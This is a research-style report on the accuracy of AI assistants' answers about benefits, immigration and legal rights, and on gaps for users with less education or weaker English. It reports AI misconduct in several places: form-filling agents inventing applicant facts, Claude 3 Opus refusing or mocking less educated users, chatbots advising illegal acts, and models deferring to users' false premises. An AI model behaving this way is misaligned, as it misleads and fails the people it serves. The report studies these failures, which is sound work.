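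The reference answers are also synthetic. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, less than half a percent of the total, and any error by Qwen in the unreviewed pairs would make a correct answer look wrong. Each question comes with an imaginary asker's education and digital skills, but the published scores aren't broken down by either.

The Open Data Institute describes how GPT-OSS-20B misstated who can get Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. The model told a carer that they would qualify only as the guardian of a child who had died, and that receiving other benefits for the child ruled them out. Such an answer would wrongly discourage a carer from claiming. Qwen3-32B made the opposite mistake when it told a pregnant woman that she could get a Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where the grant isn't available. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly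 said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily.

All three are fairly small open models, and the ChatGPT models in the study are also well behind current ones. Newer systems with web search may well avoid these errors, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them.

### New York's chatbot and the people who never used it

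In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners understand city rules. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in early 2024 and found that it recommended breaking the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes several of the answers. The chatbot suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which help people with low incomes pay rent. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It failed to give the correct minimum wage, and it told businesses they could refuse cash, which a city law from 2020 forbids.

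Unlike the other errors in this section, these would probably harm people other than the chatbot's users. A landlord who followed the chatbot's advice might eventually face a complaint, but a tenant with a voucher would lose the apartment first. She would see only the landlord's refusal, so she couldn't catch the chatbot's mistake. The workers would get smaller tips, and refusing cash would mostly affect people without bank cards. All these people are more likely than the business owners to be poor, and a survey of the chatbot's users would miss them.

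The journalists chose questions to probe for problems, so their findings don't give an error rate. The case does show how slowly a government may react to a known fault. Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas". He kept the chatbot online anyway and promised to improve it. The city later corrected some answers, seemingly narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice.

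That warning is hard to reconcile with the chatbot's purpose, which was to help business owners check the rules. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. The city had taken it down by February 4, 2026, nearly two years after the first reports, and now directs visitors to its regular website.

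### When the assistant fills in the form

An assistant that acts for a person can make mistakes that the person never reads. Propel's small trial of ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork gives some idea of how this happens. Propel's staff supplied nine facts about an imaginary single woman with no income and $5,000 in the bank. Both assistants cut an overlong phone number to ten digits.

Both agents did some things well. They found the right websites in California and Florida, even though the staff had used the words "food stamps", which appear on neither site. They also continued past the minimum application, which is a name, an address and a signature. That is enough to start the state's 30-day deadline, but the state needs much more to decide whether someone qualifies.

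Propel found that when a form asked for information the agents didn't have, they usually guessed, even on points that could affect eligibility or the amount of the benefit. Both avoided handling a Social Security number. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one and would provide it later, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one and was waiting, though the staff had told them neither of these things. Claude also gave contradictory answers about her marital status, although the instructions described her as single and both forms offered that option.

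A person can see a wrong answer in a chat and may question it. If an assistant fills in a long application, the person would have to reread every page to find an invented statement before signing the form as true. A caseworker might notice a missing Social Security number and ask about it, but would have less reason to question a plausible guess about rent or household members.

Sometimes the agents caught errors. Given an image of a bank statement, Claude pointed out that the balance differed from the one on the application, a discrepancy a tired applicant could easily miss. But Claude couldn't upload the statement. ChatGPT uploaded it without commenting on the balance.

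Neither agent finished within an hour without help. Claude froze the Florida site while struggling with a drop-down menu, and ChatGPT got stuck in loops after clicking the wrong things. Propel thinks people are unlikely to rely on agents for SNAP applications while they are this frustrating to use. That protects people for now, but it will stop doing so if agents become faster before they stop guessing. Propel used top-tier paid accounts and tested one simple household, so the trial can't show how often such errors occur, or how agents would handle a household with three children and two part-time jobs.

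### Immigration and legal questions

The best-known figures on legal accuracy are out of date. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues at Stanford found that chatbots gave false answers to between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite these figures but accept that models have improved greatly since. The Stanford questions were also unlike most of what people without lawyers need to know, such as how long they have to answer a summons. Fabricated citations still appear in court filings, including some by prominent law firms.

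More recent tests on immigration questions give very different results depending on what material the model is given. In *ImmigrationQA*, Shportun (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 101 questions about US immigration law without documents or web search. The model answered 24.8% of them fully correctly and averaged 1.52 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Immigrants probably get better answers from chatbots than that result suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers from the source documents, then graded all the answers, including its own. Some of the questions make little sense outside their source document, such as one about the majority the Senate needs to waive "paragraph (1)". Most chatbots can also search the web. But nearly half the questions and answers in the training data involve a date, fee, form number or regulation that could change, so a model working from memory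 may give an outdated answer.

The errors that Shportun prints come from a much smaller model that he trained himself, but they show how a nearly correct answer can mislead. When asked what an immigration officer should do once an applicant for a waiver has shown "extreme hardship", the model answered that the officer should approve the application. The officer must still weigh the whole case and can refuse. A family that believed the model might leave out other evidence that could have helped them.

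*Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested two open models on 52 invented profiles of people whom French employers wanted to recruit from abroad. Letting the models consult documents before answering, known as retrieval, improved the guidance from both. It helped most with choosing the right type of permit, which matters because someone who applies for the wrong one may have to start again.

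Models do better still when they get both the complete rules and the relevant facts. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave leading models both for the English-language requirement in UK immigration, and the models got all 43 scenarios right. The models had more trouble with exceptions to exceptions, where a rule applies unless B is true, but still applies if C overrides B. The researchers tested this with an invented law about certifying spacecraft, and in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios wrong. They ran each of those seven another ten times, and it never gave the right answer. So a person who asked the same chatbot again to be safe could get the same wrong answer and feel reassured.

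All the errors in the March tests were wrongful rejections of people or claims that qualified. If models make the same mistake with benefits rules, they will tend to discourage eligible people from claiming. A prompt written to fix the problem cut the wrong rejections from 7 to 4 but produced 20 wrong approvals. By April the model got nearly all the scenarios right, with no announced change of version. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company piloting a rival system that applies rules with conventional software, so they have an interest in making language models look unreliable. Even so, their finding that accuracy can change without notice matters to any agency or charity that tests an assistant once and then relies on the result.

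The perfect scores on the English-language requirement suggest that many mistakes in ordinary use come from missing rules or facts more than from an inability to apply a simple rule. The SNAP results fit this, since scores rose when models could search and ask questions. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test in which models predicted the outcomes of civil cases, fits it too. Claude Opus 5's agreement with the real judgments, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 without follow-up questions, 0.56 with well-aimed questions and 0.39 with poorly aimed ones.

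Lou and Shin argue that the standard legal benchmarks hide this problem, because an expert has already picked out the relevant facts and made clear what stage the case has reached. The scores are therefore an upper bound on how well a model would serve a self-represented litigant, who may bury the key date in a long story or leave it out. Public Benefits Bench is closer to real life because it starts from a short question, but its AI client answers every follow-up accurately.

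There seems to be no comparable recent test of how assistants answer questions about legal rights that tenants, debtors or workers have worded themselves, with an expert checking the answers. Legal aid offices could help build one by recording the questions they hear every day, with permission and without names, before a lawyer rewords them.

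## Whether assistants answer less educated and less fluent users worse

The example with Groups A and B assumed the assistant is wrong equally often for everyone. If it is wrong more often for people with little schooling or weak English, the gap between the groups widens. For instance, raising Group B's error rate from 20% to 25% would raise the group's uncorrected mistakes from 105 to 131. In a well-known experiment, one 2024 model did much worse for such people. Studies of newer models find smaller differences, mostly in how complete or useful the answers are, but very few of these studies use questions about benefits or the law.

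### The MIT study

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, MIT researchers Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user, and compared the answers. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. Another described Alexei, who comes "from small village in Russia" and likes fishing and old cars.

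On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower for less educated people and for non-native speakers of English. The drop was largest for people who were both. On SciQ, GPT-4's drops were not statistically significant in the main test, although MIT News' *Study*, the university's own account, describes significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions.

A further test used closely matched biographies, so that the two people from each country differed only in their education. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model got right:

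| Person asking | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

The dramatic result comes mostly from Claude 3 Opus, whose score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's barely changed. Llama did worse with any biography, and almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the extra text itself may have lowered its scores.

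Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which count as failures in these scores. Across both sets of questions, it declined to answer less educated foreigners 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.61% for questions with no biography and 3.01% for less educated Americans. It refused to tell one less educated foreigner when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it told everyone else. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated people. Someone asking about a benefit would at least notice a refusal, but might well give up because of it.

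When asked how to beat inflation, Claude answered as if it were the villager, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Replies like this suggest that it mistook the biography for a role to play. If so, some of the drop came from a confusing prompt that few real users would write.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that people don't normally introduce themselves this way. Their multiple-choice science questions also differ greatly from a question like "do I have to report that my hours got cut?" The researchers presented the paper at a major AI conference in January 2026, but GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other two models in 2024, so the results describe older systems. The setup has become more realistic in one way, because chatbots now remember details about their users between conversations, as MIT News points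 out. A stored note that someone left school early could work much like a biography.

### Questions in non-native English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied how well requests were written, without describing the person who wrote them. They took requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate them into English of varying quality. One poor version begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In September 2026 they published results for 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 5,000 of these prompts. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5.

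They scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on five qualities that English teachers look for in an essay: content (relevant, well-developed ideas), vocabulary, grammar, mechanics (spelling and punctuation) and organization. A prompt that scored one point higher on one of the first four got an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, with content and mechanics making the most difference. They left organization out of this estimate because it overlapped too much with the other qualities.

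For comparison, a model ten times as large gained about 0.21 points. If the effects add up, a prompt with the lowest score on all four qualities would get an answer roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a prompt with the highest score on all four. That would be a big difference, though the gap between two ordinary users would usually be much smaller.

Bad grammar by itself may not do much harm. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. The models didn't copy people's spelling mistakes, but in a separate test, three models did copy weak organization and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with an appeal letter might therefore get one that is correctly spelled but badly argued.

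These ratings measured the overall quality of answers, so they don't show that less fluent people get more false information. The researchers discuss them under the heading of correctness, but the prompts asked for emails, summaries, stories and other writing. The researchers also gave the rating model a good translation of each request and the tested models a poor one, so an answer could lose points because the poor translation had dropped something. A human check of 100 translations gave an average score of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, which suggests that such losses were usually minor. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

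Some users with limited English find that chatbots understand them well. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), four participants, more than half of the group, felt they could communicate effectively in short or broken English. One participant struggled with words in the replies. But the study was tiny, and users can more easily judge whether a reply is comforting than whether it gives the right income limit for a benefit.

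The closest evidence on law comes from Lou and Shin, who altered a sample of law exam questions to look more like the writing of self-represented litigants. All three models they tested did worse on the altered questions. They also cite work from 2023 in which typos and grammatical errors cut performance on a range of tasks by 20% to 33%, though current models probably handle typos better.

### Simple questions and thinner answers

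A clear question can still suggest that the person asking knows little about the subject. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how assistants respond in such cases, using 60 low-risk health questions. They wrote each one in English and Chinese, formally and informally, and with and without medical vocabulary. For example, one version of a question names the "GAD-7" anxiety scale, while another asks about a "7-question checklist" for worry.

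The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never refused or buried their answers in disclaimers. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five models gave less substantive answers to the plainer questions. The researchers scored answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with worse scores for leaving out thresholds, timelines, warnings, explanations or next steps. Plain wording worsened scores by an average of 0.117 points.

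The average loss was small, but some individual losses were large. Depending on the model, the plainer question got an answer at least one point worse in 17% to 26% of matched pairs, and at least two points worse in 1% to 3%. The reverse must also have been common, since the published figures for GPT-5.4 imply that the plainer question got the better answer in perhaps one pair in eight.

One of the larger losses came when GPT-5.4 answered a question about choosing foods with a low glycemic index, which measures how quickly a food raises blood sugar. It gave a cutoff of 55 and the reason for it when the question was worded technically, but its answer to the plain version, though fluent and accurate, left out both.

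Leaving out a threshold like this could be serious in advice about benefits. If an assistant told the woman in Kansas to report a "big" cut in her hours, the advice would be true and easy to read, but she couldn't act on it without knowing about the 20-hour limit. An audit that checked only for false statements would miss the omission.

Some of the omissions in the study matter less. In another pair, about caffeine in pregnancy, the answer to the plainer question left out how a fetal enzyme clears caffeine, which few people need to know. Some of the plain questions also call for less detail. A technical question about the HPV vaccine asks for its "mechanism of immune protection", while a plain Chinese version asks how the vaccine helps the body prevent infection. A shorter answer to the plain version may be what the person wanted. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether readers understood the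 answers, and some people may learn more from the less detailed ones.

The choice of model mattered much more than the wording. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.65 points worse than GPT-5.4, more than five times the effect of plain wording. Opening an English question by citing a medical authority made answers 0.116 points worse, about as much as plain wording did. Informal phrasing alone had almost no effect, so the drop in quality seems to come from missing technical terms rather than a casual tone.

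### Questions in Spanish and other languages

The clearest evidence that assistants answer worse in Spanish comes from questions about the 2024 US election. Five leading models gave incorrect information in more than half of their Spanish answers, compared with 43% of their English ones (Fortune, 2024). One reason is that models answered some Spanish questions about US elections with information about elections in Latin America or Spain (Dugdale, Palta and Olavarría, 2024). The same mistake about benefits could lead a Spanish speaker in Texas to look for a program that exists only in Mexico.

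A subtler version of the mistake would be to describe the right program but give the wrong state's rules. Illinois News Connection's *AI Helps Close the Spanish Legal Information Gap in IL* (2026) includes a warning that AI-generated legal answers may overlook state or city law, a problem that English speakers face too.

*Lost in Translation?* (2026), a medical study with nearly the same title as Zhou and colleagues' paper, also found that ChatGPT-4o answered patients' questions about digestive diseases less accurately in Spanish than in English. But ChatGPT-4o came out in 2024, and there seems to be no published comparison of how current models answer SNAP questions in the two languages.

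More recent tests suggest the gap depends heavily on the language. In February 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI put 2,100 news questions to six commercial chatbots in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots got over 90% right, and accuracy was lower mainly in Hindi. In Xu and colleagues' study, four of the five models gave more complete answers in Chinese than in English. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an evaluation of 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in those with non-Latin scripts or little digital text.

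People who ask in Spanish may therefore now be at less of a disadvantage than people who ask in Nepali or Haitian Creole. Tests in smaller languages are also less dependable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that AI graders differed from human ones on more than 5% of labels in six of ten languages. Human reviewers in that project also found the supporting information better in English answers than in Farsi ones. Few legal tests cover languages other than English, according to *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025).

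### Misreading the question or guessing who wrote it

A model might answer a poorly written question badly because it misunderstands the words, or because the wording leads it to treat the writer as foreign, poor or uneducated. Rephrasing can clear up a misunderstanding, but it won't help much if the model already has personal details about the writer, either stored or from earlier in the conversation.

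The studies by Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations, because they changed the wording of the question. The MIT study can, because it kept each question the same and changed only the biography, but the models it tested are old. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) is the best recent test of this kind. It kept one set of worrying symptoms fixed, including a two-week headache and blurred vision, and varied what the patient said about their circumstances.

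All three models he tested changed their advice when patients stated their circumstances, although the effect was weak for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room to 23% of patients who lived in one of the city's nicer areas and 73% of those in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it to 63% of privately insured patients and all uninsured patients. When patients gave only a ZIP code, Gemini still recommended the emergency room more often to those from poorer areas (75% against 64%), while the other two models showed no reliable difference.

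At least one recent model infers poverty from a ZIP code and changes its advice. The change favored the poorer patients, since the symptoms warranted urgent attention for everyone. Gemini's explanations never mentioned income or location, so a patient could not have known about the inference or corrected it. A similar guess about someone asking about food assistance might lead a model to encourage her to apply, which would help if she qualifies. Wong used a single set of symptoms, so the change may not favor poorer people in other situations.

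Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, come closest to the subject because they used questions about US benefits and legal rights. They added the same yes-or-no question to the end of real chatbot conversations from people whose gender, ethnicity, age and other traits they knew. Although the benefits questions included all the facts needed to decide eligibility, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified.

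The average shifts were small. In the charts for gender and ethnicity, they reach only about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" by two or three percentage points. Kearney and colleagues measured the consistency of answers, not their accuracy. The earlier conversations also covered different topics, which may have affected the answers. Kearney and colleagues recorded people's education too, but they do not list it among the traits with the strongest effects.

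Kearney and colleagues also cite several studies in which models did worse on tasks involving African American English, and one in which models recommended harsher sentences for its speakers. Many such studies used artificial or stylized examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) instead used 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, scored 0.91 out of 1 at identifying five grammatical features of the dialect. Misreading is therefore a less likely explanation for any worse answers from that model, but a model that recognizes a dialect well could also use it to guess who is writing.

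### Where the differences might come from

Training data is the most obvious possible cause. Models learn from far more text in English than in most other languages, and that text includes prejudices about foreigners and people with little schooling. This would explain weak performance in less common languages and some of the stereotyping in Claude 3 Opus's replies. But developers can evidently reduce stereotyping a lot. *SocioEval* (2026) found biased responses about social class in under 2% of replies from two Claude models, 5% to 7% from two OpenAI models and 28% to 34% from two Mistral models. These figures don't measure whether the models' factual answers were right.

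Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with its user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model may learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

A model's tendency to agree with users could hurt this group even if the model never guesses anything about them. Someone who has heard that people with savings can't get SNAP may ask, "I have savings, so I can't apply, right?" A caseworker would be much less likely to phrase the question that way. Stanford HAI found that chatbots became much less accurate when a question rested on a slightly false premise. If the same is true of benefits questions, a model that treats everyone identically would still be wrong more often for people who know less about the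 rules.

The less detailed answers in Xu and colleagues' study may have a more benign cause. The researchers suggest that models take plain wording as a sign of low expertise and then simplify the content along with the language. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results, since the answers were accurate and mainly lost detail. Models could easily make this mistake when answering questions about benefits, where most of the detail consists of conditions and exceptions.

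### How much this applies to current models

No published study seems to show or rule out that the strongest commercial models of late 2026 give more wrong answers about benefits or legal rights to people with little education or weak English. The evidence from 2026 makes it fairly likely that at least some models give these users modestly worse or less complete answers. A gap as large as Claude 3 Opus's now seems unlikely for clearly worded questions in English, because the newer models in Xu and colleagues' study rarely refused and the average differences were small. A large gap remains quite plausible for questions in less common languages.

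Even a small loss of detail could matter if the missing detail is a deadline or an income limit, and the averages can't show how often that happens. The SNAP scenarios from Vals AI come with expert criteria for a good answer. Researchers could rewrite the opening questions in plain English, non-native English and Spanish, keeping the facts the same, to see whether models leave out more of what people need and which criteria they miss.

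## What users leave out, and whether they notice a wrong answer

Suppose the woman in Kansas asks an assistant whether the $300 her brother sends her each month counts as income for SNAP. It generally does if it is a gift, but not if she has promised to pay him back, because SNAP doesn't count loans as income. She may think of the money as help from her brother and never mention the promise. The assistant could then tell her to report the loan as income, which might reduce her benefit. One SNAP applicant interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) said that caseworkers don't treat such cases consistently.

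People with legal training are better at picking out the facts that matter. In a pilot study for *LexPilot*, the Chinese test of legal consultations, 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, had two minutes to read each of 50 real civil cases, then wrote about it from memory to an imaginary legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had identified the key fact for each. The law students included 86.6% of these facts and the other students 68.1%, although the other students' messages were only about 10% shorter. The other students left out at least one of the two facts in 44% of their messages, compared with 21% for the law students.

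The pilot partly measured how well students remembered a case they had read about for two minutes. A tenant who has lived with her own case for months is less likely to forget what happened. But students write more easily than most people with low literacy, and they weren't facing eviction, so it is hard to tell whether the people most at risk would leave out more or less than these students did.

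### What assistants do when a fact is missing

An omission would do little harm if the assistant noticed it. The LexPilot researchers gave the incomplete messages to three models and had another model sort the replies:

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that facts were missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gave general advice covering the different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
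| Gave general advice that ignored the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the outcome anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The researchers emphasize how rarely the models' replies mentioned that facts were missing. Replies that cover the different possibilities can be nearly as useful, if the reader can work out which one applies to them. But about 60% to 68% of replies did neither, giving no sign that a missing fact mattered.

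In one message, a man said that a woman's sheep had eaten his crops and that he had taken one of her sheep in return. The police mediated, and the two of them signed a document. She later took 500 bundles of his cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 told him he could "absolutely sue" her, without asking whether the document had given her the cornstalks.

Newer models still have trouble asking for missing information. LexPilot's main test required models to do this, and Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten tested, failed to ask a useful question in 26% of cases, even with two attempts. It and two other leading commercial models did worst on disputes about amounts of money, which is worrying for benefits, where so much depends on amounts. In *InsufficiencyBench*, a 2026 test that uses US legal questions with important facts removed, the median of the ten models tested identified only 44% of what was missing.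 Models tended either to hedge about everything or to make up the missing facts and treat them as true.

People also get facts and rules wrong when they describe their problems. *DLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultations, finds that models sometimes accept a client's misunderstanding of the law and "package it as a professional conclusion". Models also did worse with the clients who most needed guidance.

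Users can also give a model the facts without saying what they want. Someone who asks how to fight an eviction may really want two more months to find another apartment. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers who reviewed chatbot advice, including specialists in immigration and foreclosure, criticized the chatbots for answering before they understood the user's situation and goals.

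People who find writing difficult probably leave out more, but the most striking figures come from simulated patients. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tested a tool that helps patients choose an antidepressant. The first item the tool retrieved was correct 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% of the time for those with limited literacy. Because the patients were simulated, the gap partly reflects how the researchers expected people with limited literacy to behave.

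### A medical trial with nearly 1,300 people

The closest large experiment with real people comes from medicine. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial, led by Andrew Bean, in which nearly 1,300 people worked through scenarios written by doctors. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some participants used a language model, and a control group used other methods, such as a web search or their own judgment. Both groups had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to the emergency department.

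The models did well on standard medical tests, but the people who used them made no better decisions than the control group, partly because they often didn't know what information the model needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). The scenarios had supplied the facts, so forgetfulness was probably not the only reason.

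The models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and often mixed good and bad recommendations that people struggled to tell apart. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that some people misunderstood the advice or ignored it. Ignoring the assistant protects people when it is wrong, but it also means that a more accurate assistant won't help everyone.

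The communication problems probably also apply to benefits and law, since a tenant may have as little idea as a patient of which details matter. The comparison with the control group applies less well, because most people have some sense of when to worry about a headache, but few have any intuition about how SNAP treats a loan. A control group answering benefits questions might do worse, which would make the assistant look better. Propel's experiment with missing SNAP deposits did find that its chat helped, though the chat came with a detailed guide and staff who could step in.

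People can also notice some mistakes in medical advice that they would miss in benefits advice. A patient may start to feel worse, but someone who wrongly believes she doesn't qualify for SNAP gets no such warning. The participants were also acting out other people's illnesses, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

### Who checks the answer

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

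Some participants checked the chatbot's answers whatever the question, while others trusted it by default. People were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when the chatbot wrote in a warm style, opening with "Amazing question!" and using emojis. Few people opened the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the pages participants visited outside AI tools.

People who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. The choice of questions may explain this, because the researchers made the chatbot's wrong answers match common misleading search results, so a search could easily confirm the mistake. Searches about benefits could mislead people in a similar way by turning up another state's rules or last year's age limit. A second chatbot may also repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same outdated page.

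Jo and colleagues studied trust among people who had applied for SNAP. They built an assistant on GPT-4o, gave it Indiana's policy manual, and let ten people try it in interviews. All ten had been denied SNAP benefits at least once. Five accepted the assistant's answers without wanting to check them, even though the interviewers had stressed that it could be wrong. Nine of the ten had a college or professional degree, including at least four of those five.

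Participants trusted the assistant for various reasons. One was impressed by how thoroughly and clearly it explained things. Another expected AI to be neutral, after a caseworker had recorded a false income in their file. People also liked that they could ask questions all day without feeling they were imposing. These are good reasons to prefer the assistant to an unfriendly caseworker, but they don't show that its answers are correct.

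One participant looked forward to using a chatbot because it would save an hour on hold, but also wanted to check its answers on the official website and by calling the SNAP office, which would add work and bring back the wait. The same person would not have given the chatbot a case number without first calling to ask whether it was safe, despite regularly emailing such information to caseworkers. Others worried that the chatbot's rules were out of date or wanted to know who would see their data.

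These findings come from a short trial during an interview, so they show what people expected to do rather than what they would do with their food money at stake. The researchers also recruited online through a Reddit forum about SNAP, and participants rated their own digital skills at 4 out of 5 on average. People with weaker digital skills might be more suspicious of the assistant, or might trust it more because the alternatives are harder for them to use.

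### What people on Reddit describe

For *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues collected 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. About 17% reported checking the AI's work against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In 30 threads (about 20%), people asked other Reddit users for feedback while they could still act on it. These groups may overlap, so at least 63% of the posts mentioned neither. The 17% is a minimum because some people may have checked without saying so.

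Fifteen people compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". People also asked Reddit, where about two-thirds of the replies in legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in forums about AI. However, the legal forums supplied only about 5% of all replies.

The most common subjects were debt and consumer problems (33%), family and probate cases (26%) and housing (22%). The researchers had no separate category for benefits and grouped immigration with business contracts. But in one account, from a person facing eviction, ChatGPT made a benefits mistake by treating caregiver grants as income. It also reminded the person in every later session to contact a law firm that takes cases for free, which was probably the most useful thing it could have done.

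In 77% of the posts, people used AI to draft documents. Some found that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of getting such a letter. These letters may work even if their legal claims are wrong, so a good outcome doesn't show that the advice was accurate.

Owens and colleagues put the ratio of good to bad outcomes in the posts at roughly 20 to 1, although their breakdown by type of opponent implies about 53 good outcomes and 5 bad ones, or 11 to 1. People reported good outcomes more often when their opponent had no lawyer (9 of 18) than when their opponent had one (8 of 31). This is expected, but the groups are so small that chance could explain the difference.

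These ratios are weak evidence of how often AI advice works. People may be more likely to post about successes, some posts may be disguised advertising, and the posts come from people who are comfortable writing about their legal problems online. More fundamentally, a mistake can appear in a post only if someone has noticed it, so the posts can't show how many other people were misled without finding out. The researchers found invented or incorrect law in about 20 posts, including one by a person who nearly failed to serve court papers because the AI had made up the court's address.

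Owens and colleagues argue that people act on AI advice because it is reassuring and reads like a lawyer's. That may well be true, but if a post doesn't mention checking the advice, we can't tell from it why the person followed it.

### Why checking is harder for people who read poorly

To catch a mistake, a person usually has to find the part of the answer that matters, doubt it, find a reliable source and compare it with her own situation. Nearly all of this takes reading. The answer about leftover SNAP money in Missouri ran to more than a thousand words, and models in the CitizenQuery tests typically made several more claims than the reference answer. A strong reader can skim for the date and then look for exceptions, but someone who reads slowly may stop at the first sentence that seems to answer the question and miss the warning that the rule varies by state.

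Users are less likely to doubt an answer given in a confident tone, because wrong answers sound much like correct ones. People who know the subject can judge an answer by its content, but others have to rely on cues such as fluency, length and official-sounding words. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text, such as a Wikipedia page, and were worse at spotting mistakes in the conversation.

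Plain language doesn't solve this problem. In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026), people used a chatbot to understand insurance contracts in Quebec. They liked its simple explanations, and one valued being able to ask basic questions "without feeling stupid". But the chatbot invented some legal details. One user noticed that it gave two contradictory answers to the same question. Spotting a contradiction requires remembering the first answer while reading the second, which is harder for someone struggling with each sentence.

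Links to official pages mainly help people who can use them. If an assistant told the woman in Kansas that she didn't have to report her shorter hours, and linked to the state's manual, she would have to find the reporting rule and work through its steps herself to check the answer. The link might reassure her even if she didn't open it, because a government source makes an answer look reliable.

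People with limited English have a further problem if the official page is only in English. They could ask the assistant to translate it, but they would depend on the assistant for both the answer and the evidence for it. The accountant from Bogotá might do better with a separate translation tool.

Searching the web can also make matters worse. Yazan and colleagues cite experiments on news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

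Still, people who read poorly won't necessarily catch fewer mistakes. A poor reader who always asks her daughter for help with official letters may also show her the chatbot's answer, while a graduate may trust his own judgment and ask nobody. The results for graduates in Jo and colleagues' study suggest that education doesn't reliably make people check answers.

### The missing catch rates

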